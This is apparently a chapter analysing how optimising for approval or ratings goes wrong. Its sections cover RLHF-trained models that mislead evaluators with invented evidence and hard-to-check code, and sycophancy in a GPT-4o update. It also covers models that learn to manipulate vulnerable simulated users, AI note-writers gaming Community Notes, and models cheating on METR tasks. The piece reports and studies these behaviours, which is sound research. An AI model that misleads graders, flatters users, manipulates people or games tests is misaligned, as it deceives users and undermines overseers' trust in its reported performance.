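With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The approval and error rates also show which outputs received the extra approval. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, and t the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept. Accepted wrong outputs count towards both approval and error, so subtracting the error rate from the approval rate cancels them and leaves ct − c(1 − t), or c(2t − 1).

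In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, 14.3 and 14.4 points. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, evaluators accepted no more of them than before, and practically all of the extra approval went to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, error rose by 9.6 points more than approval. Since about half of the answers were right, the rate at which evaluators accepted right answers must have fallen by roughly 10 percentage points. Approval still rose by 6 points because they accepted many more of the wrong ones.

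Carelessness does not explain these results. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, used their full three minutes on the stories, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the effect did not come from a few gullible evaluators.

The trained models had become better at making wrong outputs look right. They invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Their wrong programs were harder to read and less likely to contain the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's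 program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people evaluate a subset of 160 questions. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, the models had learned to pick the right answer but not to argue for it, which left evaluators unsure. A team choosing between the two kinds of training by human approval would have preferred the one that did not improve accuracy.

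### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training set-up produced much of the effect. They found in the code for the story task that the reward models never received the story, so the rewards could favour plausible arguments but not correct answers. The model in training received only the opening of each story. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions for them and judged that 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

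Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up with the general reward. They gave both models the whole story, replaced the original model with a newer one of 8 billion parameters because it could read longer texts, and required the new model to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had slipped from about 52 to about 50 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

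The critique covers one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation with people. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time might still be more convincing than before when it is wrong, and nobody has measured whether this one is. The programming result is also better supported than the story results. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But in a forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

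In that version, Wen's side also replies. They defend the shortened texts as common in popular training software, and explain that the task-specific reward model was not given the story so that it would imitate real raters, who can't check a long document in the time they have. This is not a very convincing account of how a well-funded laboratory trains its models, and the paper had presented its methods as standard. The explanation fits many epistemic tools better. Someone who asks about the minimum wage will not read twenty studies to check a summary of them, so a reward model trained on such people's ratings learns from unchecked judgments.

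Together, the experiment and the critique suggest that approval is a reasonable target when a tool can find the right answer and its grader can recognise it, because giving right answers is then an effective way to win approval. When neither condition holds, as in the original story task, training can raise approval only by making answers more persuasive.

### Causal or adversarial?

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the experiment is a case of intermediary intervention. Good evidence persuades people because it usually accompanies a correct answer. Training produced the appearance of good evidence directly, so approval diverged from correctness.

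One could also regard the trained model as an agent that found a way to earn the developers' reward that they had not wanted, which resembles the cobra effect. For the story task, the critique gives a reason to prefer the causal description. The model usually could not have known the right answer, so it was not concealing an answer it had worked out. In programming, wrong outputs passed tests that evaluators had only just written, which looks more adversarial, as if the model had anticipated the tests. But those tests were much like the simple ones used in the reward, so a model that had learned to pass simple tests would pass most of them without anticipating them.

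Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes of this kind can detect faulty code with near-perfect accuracy when it comes from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. This fits the view that the model was not doing anything like deliberate deception, but the probe may not transfer from one model to another.

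The causal and adversarial accounts predict different results when developers change how they check answers. If the failure is purely causal, a new kind of test will expose the model's old mistakes until someone trains a model against that test too. An agent with a stake in being approved could adjust to the new test without being trained against it. Wen and colleagues did not examine whether their models would do this, and the causal account explains their results without assuming that they would.

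### Approval from users

Unlike users who click a thumbs-up button under an answer, evaluators in the experiment had a financial reason to be right. Such users may simply be pleased with what they read. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important. They doubt the experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgements, but accept that optimising for users' feedback has already led real products to mislead people.

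The usual form of the problem is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing data on which answers people preferred and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. Both people and reward models trained to predict their preferences sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

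On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more flattering and more inclined to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, lists several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks had probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

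Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific measure of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the model. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, just as the new reward did. OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separated their effects, so it remains uncertain how much the clicks contributed.

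An average rating can also miss harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally, so developers who looked only at typical conversations would have missed the problem.

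*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for disempowerment potential, meaning that relying on the assistant could distort a person's view of reality or lead them to judgements and actions that are not really their own. Exchanges flagged as having moderate or severe potential received a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. The study also tested a preference model trained with Anthropic-style methods to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On synthetic prompts, this model sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

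The flagged exchanges were a relatively small share of the total, and people who click a rating button may differ from those who don't. A more innocent explanation for the ratings, raised in the study, is that some people may want to hand over a decision. A rating made immediately after an answer can't show whether the person wanted this or will later regret it, though a rating made in hindsight might.

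### What users learn from experience

If people noticed when a tool was wrong and stopped relying on it, inflated trust would correct itself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this in four experiments with students. Participants first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants could change their own answers afterwards.

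In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time, or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table gives the share of participants who then adopted its answer. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the final question, and the assistant was right for about half of them. In the third experiment, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

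| | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answer after each discussion | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed it (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance). With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong, but most people who were unsure still followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row. Trust started high and fell with bad experiences, although the researchers had expected it to start low and grow with good ones.

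The last piece of advice in the third experiment was always wrong, so the percentages in the bottom two rows are over-reliance rates. Feedback led to low over-reliance on the bad assistant and high over-reliance on the good one. Two thirds of the people who had seen the good assistant proved right four times then abandoned a correct answer they had been sure of to follow its wrong advice. Learning which assistant to trust was useful, but it did not help participants recognise a bad answer from an assistant that was usually right. Users of a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time have the same problem with the other 5 per cent of its answers.

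People showed some ability to judge individual answers when they had knowledge of their own. In the first discussion, before the assistant had any record, participants felt confident about the questions. Assistants that disagreed with them in that discussion succeeded 84 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 57 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, in the first two experiments combined. On questions where participants were unsure, which are the kind people usually take to a fact-checker, arguing for the truth gave assistants no such advantage.

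Participants' ratings did not always match their behaviour. Those without feedback followed the consistently right assistant and the consistently wrong one equally often, but afterwards they said the right one had made fewer errors (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). Here, their ratings reflected accuracy better than their behaviour did. In the study of clarifying questions, behaviour changed but ratings of general trust did not. Neither kind of measure is reliable enough for developers to use alone.

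These were brief conversations with psychology students, and no developer sets out to make an assistant that is always wrong. But participants in the feedback groups had an advantage most users lack: they learned the correct answer immediately after every discussion. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial or career advice comes late and is mixed up with the effects of other causes, and that for many historical and political questions it never comes.

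Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense in "small worlds", where the options and possible outcomes are known and someone can determine which answers were correct. Outside them, people may not know what their options are or what they want, and using the AI system may change their goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol would focus instead on how people structure a decision and choose a strategy for making it, although they acknowledge that most people find it hard to call a decision good when it turned out badly.

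The minimum-wage tool works in both kinds of setting. Better data could settle, at least in principle, whether employment in a region fell after a minimum-wage rise. Whether the region should raise the minimum wage again also depends on what its people want. Developers can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates for the tool's verdicts on the first question once the answer is known. They can't do this for its advice on the second, because there is no agreed list of right and wrong answers. A good score on the first question is no evidence that users' trust in the tool's advice on the second is well placed.

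## Adversarial failure: when others have a stake in the score

A page full of citations can raise trust ratings without anyone setting out to mislead the developers. But once a score determines something people care about, such as which claims the public sees or which product sells, some of them will try to manipulate it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is Campbell's law if they already had a motive, and a cobra effect if the regulator's reward created the motive.

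### A lobby that knows the metric

The behavior of the lobby that wants people to believe a minimum-wage rise cost jobs is an example of Campbell's law. The developers of the explaining tool choose web pages using the score M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is how sound a page is and X is how confident it sounds. The lobby knows this and promotes pages using its own score, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is how strongly a page supports the lobby's claim.

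This product is high both for confident pages that support the claim and for hesitant pages that oppose it. Promoting hesitant opponents helps the lobby only because the developers later filter for confidence. If G_A is independent of both G_R and X, the covariance between the lobby's goal and its metric is Var(G_A) times the average of X. That average is zero over all pages but positive among those with a high M_R.

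Suppose there are 800 pages, 100 for each combination of sound or weak, confident or hesitant, and supporting or opposing the claim. Soundness adds 2 to a page's score, confidence adds 1 and hesitancy subtracts 1. If the developers keep pages that score at least 1, they keep 600, half on each side. The lobby now promotes pages with a positive M_A until readers no longer see the others. That leaves 200 confident pages for the claim and 200 hesitant ones against it, so a count of the two sides still looks balanced. But the developers' filter keeps all 200 supporting pages and only 100 opposing ones. If the developers require a score of 3 instead, they keep only 100 pages, all of which support the claim.

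Those 100 pages are all sound, so developers who care only about soundness have lost nothing. They do lose if the lobby's goal conflicts with theirs, as it does when the lobby wants misleading pages (G_A = −G_R). For this case, the table shows the developers' scores when tone counts as much as soundness and when it counts twice as much.

| Kind of page | G_R | Score if tone counts equally | Score if tone counts double | Does the lobby promote it? |
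|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, confident | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Sound, hesitant | 1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Misleading, confident | −1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Misleading, hesitant | −1 | −2 | −3 | No |

Before the lobby acts, the top-scoring pages are sound under either weighting. Once only the promoted pages are visible, they all score 0 under equal weighting, so the developers choose among them at random. If tone counts double, the developers always choose misleading pages.

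The lobby has not altered any pages. Tone used to be noise, unrelated to soundness, but the lobby's selection has linked a confident tone to weak pages. This is a regressional failure that the lobby has made worse on purpose. The lobby could also cause an extremal failure by publishing pages far more confident than any the developers had tested, or a causal failure by rewriting weak pages in a confident tone.

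### A contractor paid by the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant write a cobra effect as a change in the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R. Suppose a contractor has ten hours to improve an explanation. An hour of checking evidence raises readers' understanding by 1 and the rating by 0.5, while an hour of polishing raises the rating by 1 and leaves understanding unchanged. The contractor takes some pride in accurate work, so each hour of checking is worth 0.4 to them.

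Without a bonus, the contractor spends all ten hours checking, which gives an understanding of 10 and a rating of 5. The developers then pay a bonus of 1 per rating point. An hour of checking is now worth 0.9 to the contractor and an hour of polishing is worth 1, so the contractor spends all ten hours polishing. The rating rises to 10 and understanding drops to zero. With a bonus of 0.5 per point, checking would still be worth more (0.65 against 0.5), and the contractor switches to polishing only when the bonus exceeds 0.8.

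The developers could not have learned from data collected before the bonus that polish affects the rating. Nobody polished then, so polish never varied, and the rating seemed to depend on checking alone. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the agent as finding a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when the regulator studied the metric.

A contractor who writes as before but submits the best-rated of many drafts produces the non-causal version.

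### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is the best-studied case of an epistemic metric in which many people have a stake. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other contributors rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones the public sees. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch and at first used majority rule. In March 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

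Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out how the algorithm works. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency cannot explain. The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

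Suppose two camps of equally lenient raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ is 0.17, the algorithm's estimate from X's data. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, then 0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0. The solution is i_n = 0.33 and f_n = 0.5, so the note fails. Recruiting more raters from the camp that rates it 1 would get the note shown under majority rule, but it does not change these equations. If both camps rate the note 1, i_n is 0.83 and the note passes.

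The real algorithm also penalises large values, and penalises i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. It therefore attributes as much as possible to viewpoint and gives low scores to notes with few ratings.

Campbell's law depends on agents knowing the metric, and here they do. The code is public, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents that the platform announced the new rule publicly and showed raters a banner about it.

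### Biased and coordinated raters

Truong and colleagues ran the public code on simulated ratings, because one can know which notes are truly helpful only in a simulation. Each main dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Even when every rater was honest and neither side was polarised, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful notes. When raters differed widely in leniency, it missed more than 80 per cent. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3 per cent, which suggests that sparse ratings cause many of the misses.

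The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12 per cent of raters marked down every helpful note, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When about 20 per cent targeted only notes with one viewpoint, all the helpful notes on that side disappeared and the other side's were unaffected. With polarised raters, or raters who chose notes by viewpoint, as few as 5 per cent could suppress nine tenths of the notes they targeted.

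To filter out such raters, the system removes anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This works while bad raters are rare, but once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings match and the filter no longer removes them.

The dataset behind the simulation contains more than a million raters, so 12 per cent would be about 140,000 accounts. A group that cares about a single note needs far fewer. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which used historical data from X, found that with fewer than ten ratings per note, coordinated voters could make as many as 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes look like points of agreement. X has since deployed countermeasures.

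Evidence about what real raters do is harder to interpret. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that the algorithm had selected for display between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2 per cent later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Ratings rose by 39 per cent as soon as a note became public. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became less so. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposing raters' later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

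Chuai and colleagues conclude that the disappearances reflect polarised or strategic rating more than poor notes. Opposing raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which supports this view. But leaving out mostly negative ratings would raise scores whatever the raters' motives. Some notes would also have disappeared with impartial raters, because a note published as soon as its score crosses a threshold has probably had some luck, and later ratings will tend to lower its score. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation with their data.

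### AI writers that aim for "helpful"

Writers have a stake in the score too. Li, De and colleagues, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that AI models write notes while people keep control of the ratings. They warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model optimised for helpfulness scores learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, models trained for approval had already learned to mislead evaluators in this way.

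X admitted AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system and its largest AI writer, both of which their own company runs. In June 2026 this writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that reached "helpful" status.

The platform sets an AI writer's daily note limit by its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that count. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500, so this doubling raises the daily yield from about 5 net helpful notes to about 100. The quota protects volunteers from large numbers of bad notes, but it gives AI writers a strong reason to optimise for raters' verdicts.

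The company's writer does this at every stage. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note. Two others, one of them trained on what raters had found helpful, draft up to three notes each. Another model predicts how raters will react to the drafts, and the system keeps the best one from each drafting model. More models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another deletes submitted notes when early ratings look bad. Choosing the best of three drafts amounts to at most 0.43 nats, so most of the optimization pressure comes from the other stages.

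Choosing the right posts can raise the hit rate without improving any note. In the largest feed, the writer considers only 17 per cent of posts. The full feed includes 73 per cent of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes, and the filtered feed includes 56 per cent. Miller and colleagues intend the filter to save raters' time, and it probably does, but it also makes the hit rate a poor guide to how the writer would do on the posts it skips.

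Miller and colleagues report ratings, views and speed, but did not check the notes' accuracy. They cite a 2024 study in which 97 per cent of the examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI writers could earn a quota.

In an independent field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings rated the AI notes higher on average, by the widest margin among moderates. Yet only 13 per cent of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, against 18 per cent of the human ones. Timing probably explains this, since AI writers had to wait until users had flagged a post, and their notes collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51). Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes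 again scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Raters, who can also tag their reasons, more often credited AI notes than human ones with good sources (58 against 51 per cent) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15 against 22 per cent). But among people who had reservations about a note, 24 per cent tagged the AI notes as incorrect and 23 per cent the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI notes' advantage was therefore in sourcing and tone, which a persuasive but false note would imitate. The advantage in sourcing was partly real, because the AI notes cited outlets that independent reviewers rated as somewhat more credible. Li and Bakker's results show no sign of helpfulness hacking, but they rest on the judgements of raters, whom a persuasive but false note would deceive.

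### Developers who choose what to submit

AI companies compete for users' votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of providers test several models privately and submit only the score of their preferred version. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the chess-style scale such rankings use, a model with that lead over an equally good rival would be expected to win 64 per cent of votes instead of half.

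This is the same situation as the contractor submitting the best of many drafts. How much of the 100 points is real depends on the reliability of the scores, λ. If λ is 0.5, the chosen variant is about 50 points better than the average one, and the other 50 points are luck. If the variants are identical, all 100 are luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the real site in which submitting several identical or nearly identical models brought an advantage.

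Companies routinely test versions before release, and picking the one people like best may improve the product. The distortion arises when a company publishes the same score it used to make that choice. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove the part of the score that came from luck, and a rival that had submitted only once would no longer be at a disadvantage.

Other advantages would remain even if new votes were collected. *Why machines will still not rule the world* quotes another finding from the same research, that the site showed proprietary models to users more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their owners more data on what its voters like. A company that tunes a model on this data changes the model's answers. The model then reliably wins votes on the site, but its lead may not carry over to longer or more consequential tasks.

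### Bettors and the source that settles the bet

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as a probability. Each market needs a source to determine whether the event happened, and a trader with a large position can gain if that source is wrong. In 2025 there were reports that someone had edited a war map used to settle bets.

Whatever the reason for that edit, traders can have a financial incentive to influence the source that settles their bets. A trader who buys 100,000 shares at 5 cents pays $5,000 and receives $100,000 if the source reports the event. Once the trader holds the shares, any way of influencing the source that costs less than its chance of success times $100,000 is profitable on average. The incentive grows with the size of the bets, while the people who maintain a map or write a news report may earn nothing from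 the market and may not know it exists.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is metric manipulation, since an edit to the map does not move the front line. It also damages the record of everyone who forecast well, because a correct forecast of 5 per cent will be scored as a bad miss. If traders expect tampering, the price no longer estimates the probability of the event itself. With a true probability of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that someone will successfully fake the result if the event doesn't happen, the shares are worth 14.5 cents.

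### Respondents who let an AI system answer

Developers who test understanding often pay strangers to take their quizzes. These participants earn the same whether they think or not, and they can now have an AI system answer for them. When they do, the quiz measures what the AI system knows, although the developers believe it measures what readers learned.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this behaviour in surveys about drones and privacy, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant repeatedly copied questions and pasted in text, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8 per cent of participants in the standard survey on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 84 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

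The survey included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood an explanatory paragraph. Of the suspected AI users, 67.4 per cent answered it correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others. This is surprising because the leading chatbots answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them. Xu and Malkin suggest that the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much attention.

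The check therefore still detected inattention, but not AI use, and someone who had also pasted that question into a chatbot would probably have passed. It was also a weak filter, because about 31 of the 46 suspected users in this comparison passed. Excluding everyone who failed would have lowered the suspected users' share of the sample only from 23 to about 18 per cent. Part of the gap may also reflect differences between the two recruitment sites, since about 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other participants came from Prolific.

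Written answers are more exposed. Suspected AI answers to an open question had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the other answers. A grader who awards a mark for each relevant point would give the AI answers more credit, so using open questions to test understanding could reward the participants who understood least.

Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, but participants found other ways to get paid for little effort. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used AI, some of them apparently after disabling the block. Another 29.4 per cent of responses were low quality, such as "yes" or "traffic jam" in reply to questions that called for an explanation.

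### Models that cheat on the test

The system under test can also exploit the scoring. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported that one model's result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

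Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 long tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if evaluators exclude the attempts where it cheated. METR measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. On these tasks, this model is already below that threshold under the strictest scoring but well above it under the most lenient, which could therefore give a much longer task length.

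None of the three rules measures how well the model can solve tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have properly solved any of the tasks it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. Excluding those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

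## Which failure dominates as optimisation gets stronger

Developers can optimise an epistemic metric weakly, by choosing between two pages, or strongly, by training a model on millions of ratings. Experiments contradict, at several points, the idea that the four failures appear in a set order as optimisation gets stronger, although a simple model shows why such an order looks plausible. Regressional failure would come first, as noise misleads developers who only select. Causal failure would begin when they train, extremal failure when they train too hard, and adversarial failure when a system becomes capable enough to game the metric. Wang and colleagues propose a similar sequence for AI models in training, as a framework and not a measured result. In their sequence, models first exaggerate surface features such as length, then learn shortcuts in reasoning, then exploit the biases of whatever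 judges them, and finally tamper with the tests or tools around them.

### A scale of strength

| Practice | Divergence from the original outputs | Selection or intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test between two versions | At most 0.19 nats for the choice itself | Selection, once someone has written the second version |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | Selection |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 nats | Selection |
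| Reinforcement learning on ratings | Over 200 nats in some experiments | Both |
| An agent or outside party that models the metric | No meaningful figure | Mostly intervention |

In an A/B test, a team shows two versions of a page to different readers and keeps the one that scores better. One test is very weak optimisation, but if the team runs fifty in a year on unrelated features of the page, the divergences add up to as much as 9.7 nats, about the same as picking the best of more than 40,000 drafts.

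The figures in the table are comparable within best-of-n but not between methods, because KL divergence also includes changes that do not affect the score. For example, if a tool opens its answers with one of twenty equally common greetings and training settles on a single one, that adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats. This is more than best-of-16 uses, and the ratings may not change at all. Increasing the share of answers that end with a reassuring line from a tenth to all of them adds only 2.3 nats, yet it may raise every rating.

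Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning. The method looked much more like best-of-n when they compared the two by proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the proxy and gold scores, then reached a higher peak gold score. For a single tool, the gain in rating is therefore a better common scale than KL. That scale still doesn't apply to an outside party, who has no original outputs to diverge from and may act before the developers have optimised anything.

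### One model, from selection to manipulation

Let a reader's rating be

M = G + P + noise,

where G is the quality of the explanation and P is persuasive presentation, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. All three parts are normal, independent of each other and have a variance of one. The variance of M is then 3 and the covariance of each part with M is 1, so each part supplies a third of any gain that selection brings. The best of n drafts has an expected rating of √3 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 0.98, 3.06 and 5.61 for n = 2, 16 and 1,000. Expected quality is a third of that: 0.33, 1.02 and 1.87.

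Under selection, then, no part of the score ever overtakes the others. Two thirds of the gain in score is worthless at every n, but quality keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the whole discrepancy regressional, because the developers only chose among drafts that already existed. Asking more readers about each draft would average out the noise but not the effect of presentation. Without the noise, quality at n = 1,000 would be 2.29 instead of 1.87.

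Training is different because it can raise G and P directly, but it cannot raise the noise in the same way, provided each update averages over enough ratings. Suppose that raising quality by g and presentation by p takes 4g² + p² units of effort, so that a given gain in presentation takes a quarter of the effort of the same gain in quality. For a given gain in rating, total effort is lowest when one more point takes the same effort from either source. The marginal effort is 8g for quality and 2p for presentation, so p = 4g, and four fifths of the gain in rating is presentation. This share stays the same however hard the developers train.

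For quality to decline, the model needs another feature, such as a threshold. Suppose each unit of presentation beyond 3 removes half a unit of quality, for instance because polish displaces caveats, and readers do not notice the loss. Training reaches this threshold when g is 0.75 and the rating has risen by 3.75. Beyond it, real quality is g − 0.5(4g − 3), or 1.5 − g, so it falls from 0.75 back to zero by the time the rating has risen by 7.5.

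In the final case, a third party chooses the noise. It submits a misleading draft with a quality of −1 and ordinary presentation, and gets friendly raters to inflate the score. The draft needs noise of 4.06 to match the average score of the winner among 16 honest drafts.

| Stage | Gain in rating | From quality | From presentation | From noise | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
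| Best of 16 | 3.06 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Training up to the threshold | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Training twice as far | 7.50 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Third party against 16 drafts | 3.06 | −1.00 | 0 | 4.06 | −1.00 |

Real quality is slightly below 1.87 at n = 1,000 because about one winner in eleven has presentation above 3.

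The stages appear in the tempting order only because of the assumptions. If quality and presentation were equally easy to raise, half of the gain from training would be in quality. Training until the rating had risen by 5.61 would then yield a quality of 2.81, better than best-of-1,000, without reaching the threshold. When presentation is four times as easy to raise, the same rise in rating leaves a quality of only 0.38.

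Presentation's share of the gain depends on how costs grow with the size of the change, as well as on their ratio. If costs grow with the cube of the change instead of the square, presentation supplies two thirds of the gain. If they grow with the power 1.5, it supplies 94 per cent, and if they grow in simple proportion it supplies all of it, as with the contractor who spent all ten hours polishing. The drop past the threshold depends on readers failing to notice the damage. If they marked the page down in full for it, quality would level off at 1.5 instead of falling.

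Developers could estimate one of these ratios. Shifting the mean of a normal variable with standard deviation σ by x produces a KL divergence of x²/(2σ²) nats, so a KL penalty grows with the square of the shift. If presentation's standard deviation among the original drafts is twice that of quality, the penalty for a given shift in presentation is a quarter of the penalty for the same shift in quality. To measure the two standard deviations, developers would have to score a sample of these drafts for quality and presentation separately.

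### When the true reward turns down

The threshold in the model is an assumption about readers, but quality can also start to fall because a system reaches the limits of what it can do. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew a true reward at random, made proxies by blending it with a second random reward, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases.

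They explain this geometrically. If a system's behaviour is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, every possible behaviour is a point in a solid with flat faces, and any reward is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the system towards higher proxy reward until it hits a face, then slides it along the face. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a system that starts inside the solid gains true reward at first. Sliding along a face can undo that gain, and this becomes more likely with each further face it reaches.

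The same thing can happen on a page with room for three lines, where a unit of quality takes two lines, a unit of presentation takes one, and the rating is the sum of quality and presentation. The steepest climb from a blank page adds both equally until the page is full, with one unit of each and a rating of 2. After that, the rating can rise only by swapping the unit of quality for two units of presentation, which raises the rating to 3 and reduces quality to zero. There is no noise, and the formula for the rating holds throughout. The failure is closest to extremal, because rating and quality rise together until the page is full, and then raising the rating further lowers quality.

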